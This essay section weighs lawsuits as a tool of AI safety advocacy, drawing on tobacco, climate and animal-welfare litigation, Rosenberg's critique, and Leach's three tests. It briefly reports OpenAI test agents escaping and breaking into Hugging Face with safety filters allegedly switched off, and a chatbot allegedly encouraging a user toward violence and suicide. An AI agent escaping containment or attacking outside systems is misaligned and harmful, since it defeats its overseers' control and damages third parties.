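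Lawyers' goals can conflict with what their clients want, and advocates have good historical reasons to take this seriously. In 1976 the law professor Derrick Bell criticised civil rights lawyers for pursuing school integration when many of the Black families they represented cared more about the quality of the teaching. The Legal Priorities Project said in an internal report that it wanted to avoid treating plaintiffs that way. A group can avoid the problem by suing in its own name, as LASST did over the Hugging Face attack, or by speaking only for itself in an amicus brief. But then no injured person can tell the lawyers that they have lost sight of what matters.

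Future people can't do so either. Some of Bliss's subjects therefore refused to say they represented future generations, since a lawyer must be able to take instructions from a client. Others thought they could safely assume that future people would want to survive, have their basic needs met and keep their options open. One called their approach "internal accountability", meaning they answered to their own moral reasoning and their commitment to doing the most good. As a check on themselves, some compared a project's cost with the number of children's lives the same money could save through health charities.

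The answers are reasonable on preventing extinction, because that goal doesn't require an elaborate theory of what future people want. They give less guidance on how much people alive today should sacrifice for it. One participant said it might be "almost irresponsible" to follow the values of people alive today, because they tend to ignore unlikely disasters. People do neglect such risks, but an advocate who dismisses disagreement as bias is no longer accountable to anyone.

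This matters more because the group is unrepresentative. Bliss describes the lawyers and other advocates he studied as disproportionately white, male and educated at elite institutions, although they came from many countries. He suggests that privilege may make it easier to overlook present suffering and focus on the future. Critics in the press have called existential risk a fantasy of technology billionaires. Some diplomats from poorer countries resisted the advocates' proposals, partly because the proposals seemed to draw attention away from current problems.

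The advocates' main response was to recruit more widely. A member of the Project from Kenya taught an eleven-week course to about sixty law students in Nairobi. Some of them at first found the focus on the distant future "almost ridiculous", but by the end the group rated people in the far future as most deserving of concern. Because their teacher ran the survey, it is weak evidence that the students freely changed their minds, and it shows the advocates persuading outsiders more than learning from them.

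Coalitions are a better answer. Many of the groups that joined LASST's brief in *xAI v. Bonta* had their own reasons for defending the law. Courts also limit what any small group can impose, because a judge hears the other side before deciding. That protection is weaker when advocates persuade an attorney general to negotiate in private.

### Skills and jobs

Litigation experience matters because mistakes in timing and procedure can defeat a good argument, as the former OpenAI employees discovered. Kearney and Merrill also found weak evidence that briefs by more experienced Supreme Court lawyers did better. Where each side had one amicus brief, the side with the more experienced amicus lawyer did about eight to ten percentage points better than usual, but there were only 120 such cases and the result was not statistically significant.

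Technical knowledge is harder to find among lawyers. In *Catastrophe* (2004), Posner argued that legal training teaches them to defend a position instead of testing it, and that law schools should recruit more science graduates to work on catastrophic risks. Bliss found that most of the advocates he met lacked science degrees, though they tried to reason like scientists. A lawyer doesn't need to know how to train a model, but one who misunderstood how Perplexity's shopping assistant worked would have missed the winning argument in that case.

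The work also requires speaking differently to different audiences. The people Bliss studied valued doubt among themselves and distrusted anyone who sounded too sure, but one said they had to speak "a different dialect" with policymakers. Judges also expect a firm argument. A lawyer may leave out private doubts about a legal theory, but must not mislead the court about the facts or conceal binding precedent that goes against the client.

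Paid jobs at groups like LASST are scarce. A lawyer who wants to litigate may find more openings in a state attorney general's office or at a firm that represents injured people. Lawyers in private practice can volunteer, as Quinn Emanuel's did for the *McKinniss* amici. But many large firms work for technology companies, and conflict-of-interest rules generally forbid a firm to oppose its own client in court without consent.

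## Does litigation suit the goal of preventing catastrophe?

Few lawyers do this work and it has little funding, so advocates need good reason to believe that a lawsuit can help prevent a catastrophe as well as assign blame for one. Campaigners on tobacco, climate change and animal welfare have used the courts for longer, and researchers have measured some of the results.

### The case for going to court

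A judge must rule on a properly filed claim, even if only to dismiss it, whereas a legislature can ignore a bill for years. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* argues that lawsuits over chatbots could make companies tighten their safeguards while Congress remains divided. In one such case, a father sued Google in early 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself. Google responded that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis hotline several times.

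Max Tegmark, a physicist and AI safety advocate, told Axios that such cases could lead to rules requiring companies to test for specific harms before release. He admitted that this was narrower than the testing some advocates want, but thought the cases could break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated". In *Policy in Action*, the Center for Humane Technology similarly says it hopes the suits it has helped to launch will set precedents for AI in general.

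Courts can also force companies to hand over documents. American smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954, and according to WHO's *Litigation* (2017), the industry boasted for more than forty years that it had never lost a case. Lawsuits in the 1990s then made millions of pages of internal papers public, which showed that the companies had concealed what they knew.

A company may change its plans before any verdict, because its lawyers and investors start estimating the cost of a lawsuit as soon as one looks likely. Leach (2022), in *Litigating Catastrophe*, a note in the *California Law Review*, argues that even a dismissed suit can prompt legislators to act. Leach also counts the slowness of courts as an advantage, since a case that lasts for years keeps a danger in public view much longer than a news story does.

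### The case against

Courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened, and no sum of money could compensate anyone for human extinction. Gabriel Weil's plan to award damages for near misses helps only if a near miss happens before a catastrophe. Lawsuits often take years, and a developer can release several new models in that time. Judges rarely have technical training, and a mistaken appellate ruling can bind lower courts for decades.

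A lawsuit can also target the wrong company. Plaintiffs need evidence, and the developer that tests its models most thoroughly and reports what goes wrong will supply the most. If legal costs slow that developer down, a careless competitor may overtake it, perhaps one outside the jurisdiction of American courts.

When someone on a forum for effective altruists proposed suing AI companies, one sceptic replied that finding and pursuing a good case against a company like Microsoft would probably cost millions of dollars, and that the company would then settle quietly. Another participant pointed out that companies respond to the fear of damages, so they would work on whatever kind of "safety" exposed them to the largest damages. A company facing thousands of claims that its chatbots harmed teenagers, and none over loss of control, would have good financial reasons to focus its safety staff on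 protecting teenagers.

The best-known academic sceptic is the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg, whose book *The Hollow Hope* argues that American courts rarely produce major social reform by themselves. *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts* (Dixon 2024) lists the three constraints Rosenberg identifies: constitutional rights are limited, judges are not fully independent of the other branches of government, and courts lack the tools to design policies and carry them out.

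Rosenberg's most disputed example is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. In *Ideological Preferences and Hollow Hopes*, he replies to critics that segregation had hardly changed a decade later. In his view, Southern schools desegregated because Congress passed laws in 1964 and 1965 and the executive branch was willing to enforce them. He also argues that litigation takes scarce money and people away from political work, and that supporters may mistake a symbolic victory for a real one.

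But Rosenberg's argument covers only lawsuits that try to extend rights and opportunities to large groups across the country. He accepts that courts have had major effects through product liability, citing asbestos, car safety and tobacco. The suits over chatbots and the Hugging Face attack are more like those cases than like *Brown*. A claim that the government violates people's right to life by letting companies build dangerous AI would be much closer to the kind of case he doubts.

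Rosenberg also thinks courts can succeed under certain conditions, one of which is that a ruling gives cover to people who already want to act. AI companies employ some people like that. A safety team that has failed to persuade its managers to delay a release might be more persuasive if it could cite a court order or a realistic prospect of one.

### How quickly can a court act?

Musk sued OpenAI on 5 August 2024 and lost on 18 May 2026, 651 days later. OpenAI had completed its restructuring more than six months before the verdict. The court took 95 days to deny even his request for a preliminary injunction, which is meant for urgent situations.

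The US government got a result much faster in June 2026. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

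Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains what probably made this possible. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department tell a company, by private letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters about sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, but had never used one so broadly. It published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic said the government was worried about ways around the models' safeguards, and that these weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

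S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce official, told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and that Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5. According to the German broadcaster DW, the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, apparently without needing a formal order.

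If a dangerous model were a few days from release, no private lawsuit could reliably move as fast as the Commerce Department did. But the department was fast partly because it skipped steps that slow courts down. A judge would normally have heard from Anthropic, required evidence and published reasons. Without those, outsiders cannot tell whether the order reduced a serious danger or whether, as some observers suspected, the administration was singling out a company it was already in dispute with. An order that depends on one official's judgment can also be withdrawn just as suddenly.

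Courts can move faster than they did in *Musk v. OpenAI*, which was slow because much of the case concerned what a few people had meant in emails several years earlier. When Anthropic challenged its treatment by the Department of War in March 2026, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction that same month. She was reviewing a recent government decision, and the company could show what it was losing. To get a judge to stop a model's release in time, an advocate would need facts about as clear as those, and few outsiders know enough about an unreleased model to provide them.

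### What have judges ordered?

Climate campaigners have used the courts far more than AI safety advocates have. *Global Trends in Climate Litigation* (Setzer and Higham, 2026) counts more than 3,600 climate cases in 62 countries by the end of 2025. Since 2015, at least 43 suits have sought damages from companies for their contribution to global warming, and others have tried to stop companies' high-emission activities. Courts have become more willing to hear both kinds of case, but no case of either kind has yet led to a payment or a lasting order to change a company's activities. A Dutch appeals court overturned the best-known order, which was against Shell.

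Governments have lost more often. Setzer and Higham found that 215 cases filed against governments since 2015 had reached a country's highest court, and that more than half had outcomes that favoured climate action. But a win doesn't guarantee that the law will change on time. In August 2024 South Korea's Constitutional Court ruled that a climate law was unfair to future generations because it set no targets for 2031 to 2049. The court gave the legislature until the end of February 2026 to add them, but the legislature missed the deadline. A lawyer for the young claimants nevertheless believes that the government's separate target for 2035 would have been weaker without the ruling.

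New York is a worse example. A 2019 law required a state agency to issue emissions rules by January 2024. Campaigners sued when it missed the deadline, and a judge ordered it to issue them by February 2026. The agency appealed, which put the order on hold, and the governor began lobbying to soften the law.

The Korean case is one answer to the complaint that judges lack technical knowledge. The court saw no established method for calculating how far emissions had to fall, so it identified what was missing and told the legislature to supply it, rather than picking a number itself. A judge in an AI case could similarly order a company to carry out a test it had promised, without deciding what score counts as safe.

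A court can stop a project because officials skipped an environmental assessment, as in Jeremy Rifkin's case about genetically engineered bacteria. In *Finch v. Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court held that planners had to assess the emissions from burning a well's oil, and not just from extracting it, before approving the project. Drilling at the site stopped, several other fossil fuel projects had their licences suspended, and the developers of a coal mine in Cumbria gave up. However, AI companies do not normally need such an assessment to train a model.

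### Do lawsuits make companies behave better?

The most encouraging evidence on deterrence concerns ordinary pollution. *The Spillover Effects of Environmental Lawsuits on Industry Peers* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) examines 87 lawsuits filed against leading American companies between 2002 and 2020. Over three years, the defendants' competitors cut their releases of toxic chemicals by 16.9% compared with similar firms in neighbouring industries, mainly by installing cleaner technology. The cuts reduced their profits. Competitors responded most strongly when the lawsuit alleged harm to human health.

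Advocates hope that a suit against OpenAI would have roughly this effect on Google or Meta, but there are two reasons for caution. First, Chen and colleagues chose the 87 cases from 1,278 because the defendant was an industry leader whose share price fell sharply, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a typical lawsuit. Second, factories knew how to reduce their pollution and could measure whether they had succeeded, whereas an AI company frightened by a lawsuit may not know how to make its model reliably safe.

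Research on climate lawsuits is less encouraging:

- *Climate Litigations and Corporate Emissions* examines American cases filed between 2010 and 2022. After suits that asked only for money, companies' local emissions rose. The proposed explanation is that managers came to see the payments as a predictable cost of doing business. Suits that also sought other remedies had no significant effect.
- Eliet-Doillet (2024) found that climate suits filed between 2012 and 2019 had no significant effect on emissions on average. Defendants did cut emissions when a case attracted investors' attention, but there was little sign that competitors followed.
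- *Litigation pressure and pollution* studies state laws that made it harder for shareholders to sue directors, and estimates that emissions were 48% higher after those laws took effect. Other researchers, looking at the same kind of law, found that carbon emissions fell by 19%.

The results conflict, so they give little reason for confidence in deterrence, but they do suggest that the remedy matters. LASST chose to seek injunctions and no damages over the Hugging Face attack, which avoids the problem of a company paying and carrying on as before, though the research doesn't establish that an injunction would work better.

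Investors do seem to notice lawsuits. *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (Sato, Gostlow and Higham, 2024) found that a company's share returns fell by 0.41% on average after a climate suit or an unfavourable ruling. For the largest fossil fuel producers, returns fell by 1.50% after an unfavourable ruling. Markets reacted more to new legal arguments, which most AI cases still involve. For a company worth $800 billion, 0.41% would be about $3.3 billion, far more than any advocacy group could spend on a campaign. But Eliet-Doillet found no significant average effect on company value, and a 0.41% fall is within the range of an ordinary day's trading.

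Tobacco litigation took decades to succeed. Advocates cite it most readily because the plaintiffs eventually won so much. According to *Tobacco Litigation Trials*, between 300 and 800 people sued the major companies from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s. Fewer than 30 of those cases went to trial, and appeals courts reversed the few that smokers won. In 1998, 44 years after the first suit, the four major companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years and to take steps to reduce youth smoking.

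The settlement did reduce smoking. Sloan and Trogdon (2004), in *The impact of the Master Settlement Agreement on cigarette consumption*, estimated that by 2002 it and the separate settlements with the remaining states had cut smoking rates by 13% among people aged 18 to 20 and those over 65, and by 5% among people aged 21 to 64. *The Effect of the 1998 Master Settlement on Prenatal Smoking* found that smoking in pregnancy fell by much less than the 7% to 21% that earlier research suggested would follow from the 45-cent (21%) rise in cigarette prices.

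Most of the benefit of tobacco litigation came from higher cigarette prices, and that effect is hard to reproduce with AI. Each cigarette that people don't smoke does a little good, so a price rise helps even if the product stays the same. But a single dangerous AI model could cause a catastrophe even if few people subscribed to it. A long delay would also matter more with AI, because a catastrophe could happen before the courts acted, whereas courts in the 1990s could still help millions of living smokers.

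### Three tests from the *California Law Review*

Leach's note examines when a lawsuit reduces a catastrophic risk and when it increases it. It compares two kinds of American litigation connected with climate change. Cities and states have sued oil companies over rising seas, and some asked for orders making the companies pay for protections such as sea walls. Landowners have sued the US Forest Service after a controlled burn, a small fire lit to clear dead wood, spread out of control.

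Leach approves of the sea-level suits but thinks the wildfire suits do harm. The law usually protects the Forest Service when it makes mistakes in fighting a natural fire, but gives it less protection when a fire it lit on purpose escapes. Officials therefore have a reason to avoid controlled burns, so dead wood builds up and later fires are larger. Studies of private landowners found that the threat of liability reduced both escaped burns and the total number of burns.

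Leach draws three tests from these cases. A lawsuit is most likely to help if no regulation deals with the danger, if the defendant is creating the danger and not trying to reduce it, and if the suit addresses the underlying cause. The table's first two rows give Leach's own answers, and the other rows apply the tests to AI.

| Lawsuits | Does regulation deal with the danger? | Is the defendant creating or reducing it? | Does the suit reach the cause? |
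|---|---|---|---|
| Rising seas, against oil companies | No | Creating | Yes |
| Escaped controlled burns, against the Forest Service | Yes | Reducing | No |
| *Musk v. OpenAI* | Only in part | Both | Partly, because it concerned who controls the company |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Only in part | Creating | Yes for harm to teenagers, no for catastrophe |
| LASST's suit over the Hugging Face attack | Only in part | Both | Partly, because it concerns control of AI agents |

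The test about regulation currently favours litigation. Leach described American climate policy as piecemeal and counted that as a failure to regulate. AI policy in 2026 is also piecemeal, with disclosure laws in a few states and a federal export order that lasted 18 days. If Congress gave an agency the power and staff to license dangerous models, private lawsuits would add less and might interfere with the agency's work.

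It is hard to say whether an AI developer is creating danger or reducing it, because testing a dangerous ability exposes people to a smaller risk in order to learn about a larger one. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face while running on test models. If every escape leads to a lawsuit, companies may test less, or tell regulators less about what went wrong. California's case against OpenAI now includes what the company told the state about its escaped agents.

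The comparison is limited because a forest has to burn sooner or later, whereas nobody has to build a more capable AI agent. An agent that escapes from a test could also cause the disaster that the test was meant to prevent. LASST's complaint is about how OpenAI ran the test, including its alleged decision to switch off safety filters. Leach doubts that courts can deter careless precautions without also discouraging careful ones, and the studies of landowners support that doubt. Still, a court can reduce the problem by treating concealment more harshly than a promptly reported accident.

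The test about causes creates a different difficulty, because lawsuits that target deeper causes are harder to win. The sea-level suits concern greenhouse gas emissions themselves, and four years after Leach praised them, no suit of that kind had produced damages. Garcia's suit concerned the design of one app and settled in about fifteen months. For AI, the deeper causes probably include competition between developers and the lack of any reliable way to control advanced systems, and no existing law makes either illegal.

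### Can a lawsuit make things worse?

Environmental groups have suffered a national defeat in a dispute that began locally. They joined a Colorado county in challenging a federal agency's approval of a railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah, and at first they won. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), holding that the agency did not have to consider emissions from producing and refining the oil. The Court also told judges to defer more to agencies, which affects challenges to many other projects.

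Success in court can also provoke legislators to restrict litigation. According to Setzer and Higham, a bill in Congress, the Stop the Climate Shakedowns Act, would end existing climate suits against companies. New Zealand's government has announced plans to shield companies from climate liability, and the German state of Bavaria has proposed something similar. After the *Finch* ruling, a British government review recommended that its principle should not apply to low-carbon electricity projects. AI companies have at least as much money for lobbying as most defendants in those cases.

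Advocates cannot avoid bad precedents just by not suing, however. Tamlyn Hunt sued OpenAI on his own, and Musk would have sued whether or not Encode supported him. Someone else's badly run case can do as much damage as a safety group's own. The damage depends largely on the level of the court, since a loss before a trial judge binds only the parties. The greatest danger comes from appealing a weak case, which a group can choose not to do if it controls the lawsuit.

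### What is a defeat worth?

Rosenberg's evidence did not support the idea that court rulings have a strong indirect influence even when they do not change behaviour directly, though he had originally set out to write a book arguing that they do. He found little sign, for example, that *Brown* increased public support for desegregation. Advocates often say that a failed lawsuit was worth bringing because it changed the debate, but Rosenberg suspects that talk of indirect effects is mostly a way of explaining away disappointing results.

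Other scholars think Rosenberg looked in the wrong places or expected too much, and Dixon summarises several of their replies. Michael McCann argued that Rosenberg had not accounted for how rulings raise awareness and mobilise movements. Mark Tushnet thought social change could be important even if it was slow and uneven. Kim Lane Scheppele stressed how hard it is to know what would have happened without the courts.

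In climate litigation, the clearest indirect effects have followed victories. Setzer and Higham's report cites research linking major rulings to new legislation in Ireland, Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea. It also notes that researchers cannot yet say with confidence when litigation leads to change, which leaves the value of a defeat largely unproven.

The best AI example of a useful defeat is Musk's failed request for an injunction. The ruling was only one of several pressures on OpenAI before it agreed to keep its nonprofit in control, but it suggests that a defeat can be useful when the judge's reasoning gives the company cause to worry, as it did here. A quick dismissal like Hunt's gives a company nothing to fear and may even reassure it.

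### Would the money do more elsewhere?

Legal Impact for Chickens, the animal-welfare group that forum commenters suggested as a model, is about the same size as LASST. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Legal Impact for Chickens* (2025) lists its 2024 revenue as $859,000 and says the group has filed five lawsuits since its founding in 2021. One of them, on behalf of Costco shareholders, cost more than $200,000, and the judge dismissed it for failing to state a valid claim.

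The evaluator's own numbers show how hard it is to judge such a group. A commenter on *Announcing ACE’s 2025 Charity Recommendations* noted that the evaluator expected the group's future work to prevent 343 "suffering-adjusted days" per dollar. That was 34 times its figure for a Brazilian vegetarian society. The evaluator recommended the society anyway, explaining that the lawyers' "transformative legal victories have not yet materialized". An estimate that high depends almost entirely on a small chance of a very large win, and the evaluator preferred charities with results it could already see.

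Campaigns that press companies to stop caging hens have a longer record. The Humane League, which runs such campaigns, compares its own estimate with two independent ones, of 11 hens per dollar and 12 to 160 chicken-years per dollar. These units can't easily be converted into suffering-adjusted days, and the estimates still disagree by more than a factor of ten. But campaigners can count the hens that have left their cages, which gives them a measure of results that litigators lack until they win.

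AI safety has no comparable figures for lobbying, research or litigation. Lobbying has at least had visible results. Encode helped pass California's SB 53 with three full-time employees. The $200,000 spent on the Costco case would pay a mid-level lawyer at LASST for a year, long enough to work on several amicus briefs. This comparison favours briefs and letters to officials over new lawsuits, unless a suit has unusually strong facts.

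One forum commenter hoped that donors could avoid much of the cost of litigation by funding a few early cases. Lawyers seeking large payouts would then learn from those cases how to win and bring the rest. That may work for injuries like those in *Garcia*, but a suit that asks only for safer testing yields no damages from which to pay lawyers, so charities would have to keep funding such suits. Some lawyers would find it hard to switch to technical research, so their realistic alternative to litigation is often other legal work, such as helping to draft legislation.

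### Do arguments about extinction distract from present harms?

Another objection concerns the goal itself. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, accuses AI executives of talking about the end of civilisation to distract from existing problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. He points out that some executives, including Musk, called for a pause on new language models in March 2023, but none of them paused. That September, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised its voluntary rules. A few months later, he writes, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

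The order of events is some evidence, but not proof, that the warnings caused the change in policy. *Musk v. OpenAI* also fits the theory badly, because OpenAI tried to keep Stuart Russell's views on extinction from the jury and called him a doomer. A cynic could reply that companies welcome such warnings in speeches but resist them wherever they might cost them money. If so, talk of extinction is less useful to the industry in court than in most other places.

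Safety advocates have also filed briefs jointly with other groups. The range of groups behind LASST's brief in *xAI v. Bonta* suggests that the two sets of concerns support each other, at least on transparency.

Signing a joint brief requires very little of a group, however, so it is weak evidence that the signatories would agree if they had to choose between priorities. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 are mainly concerned with children and vulnerable users, while California's suit over Hugging Face is about the control of AI agents. If OpenAI offered strong protections for children in return for weaker terms on testing, the groups that signed the brief might disagree about whether to accept.
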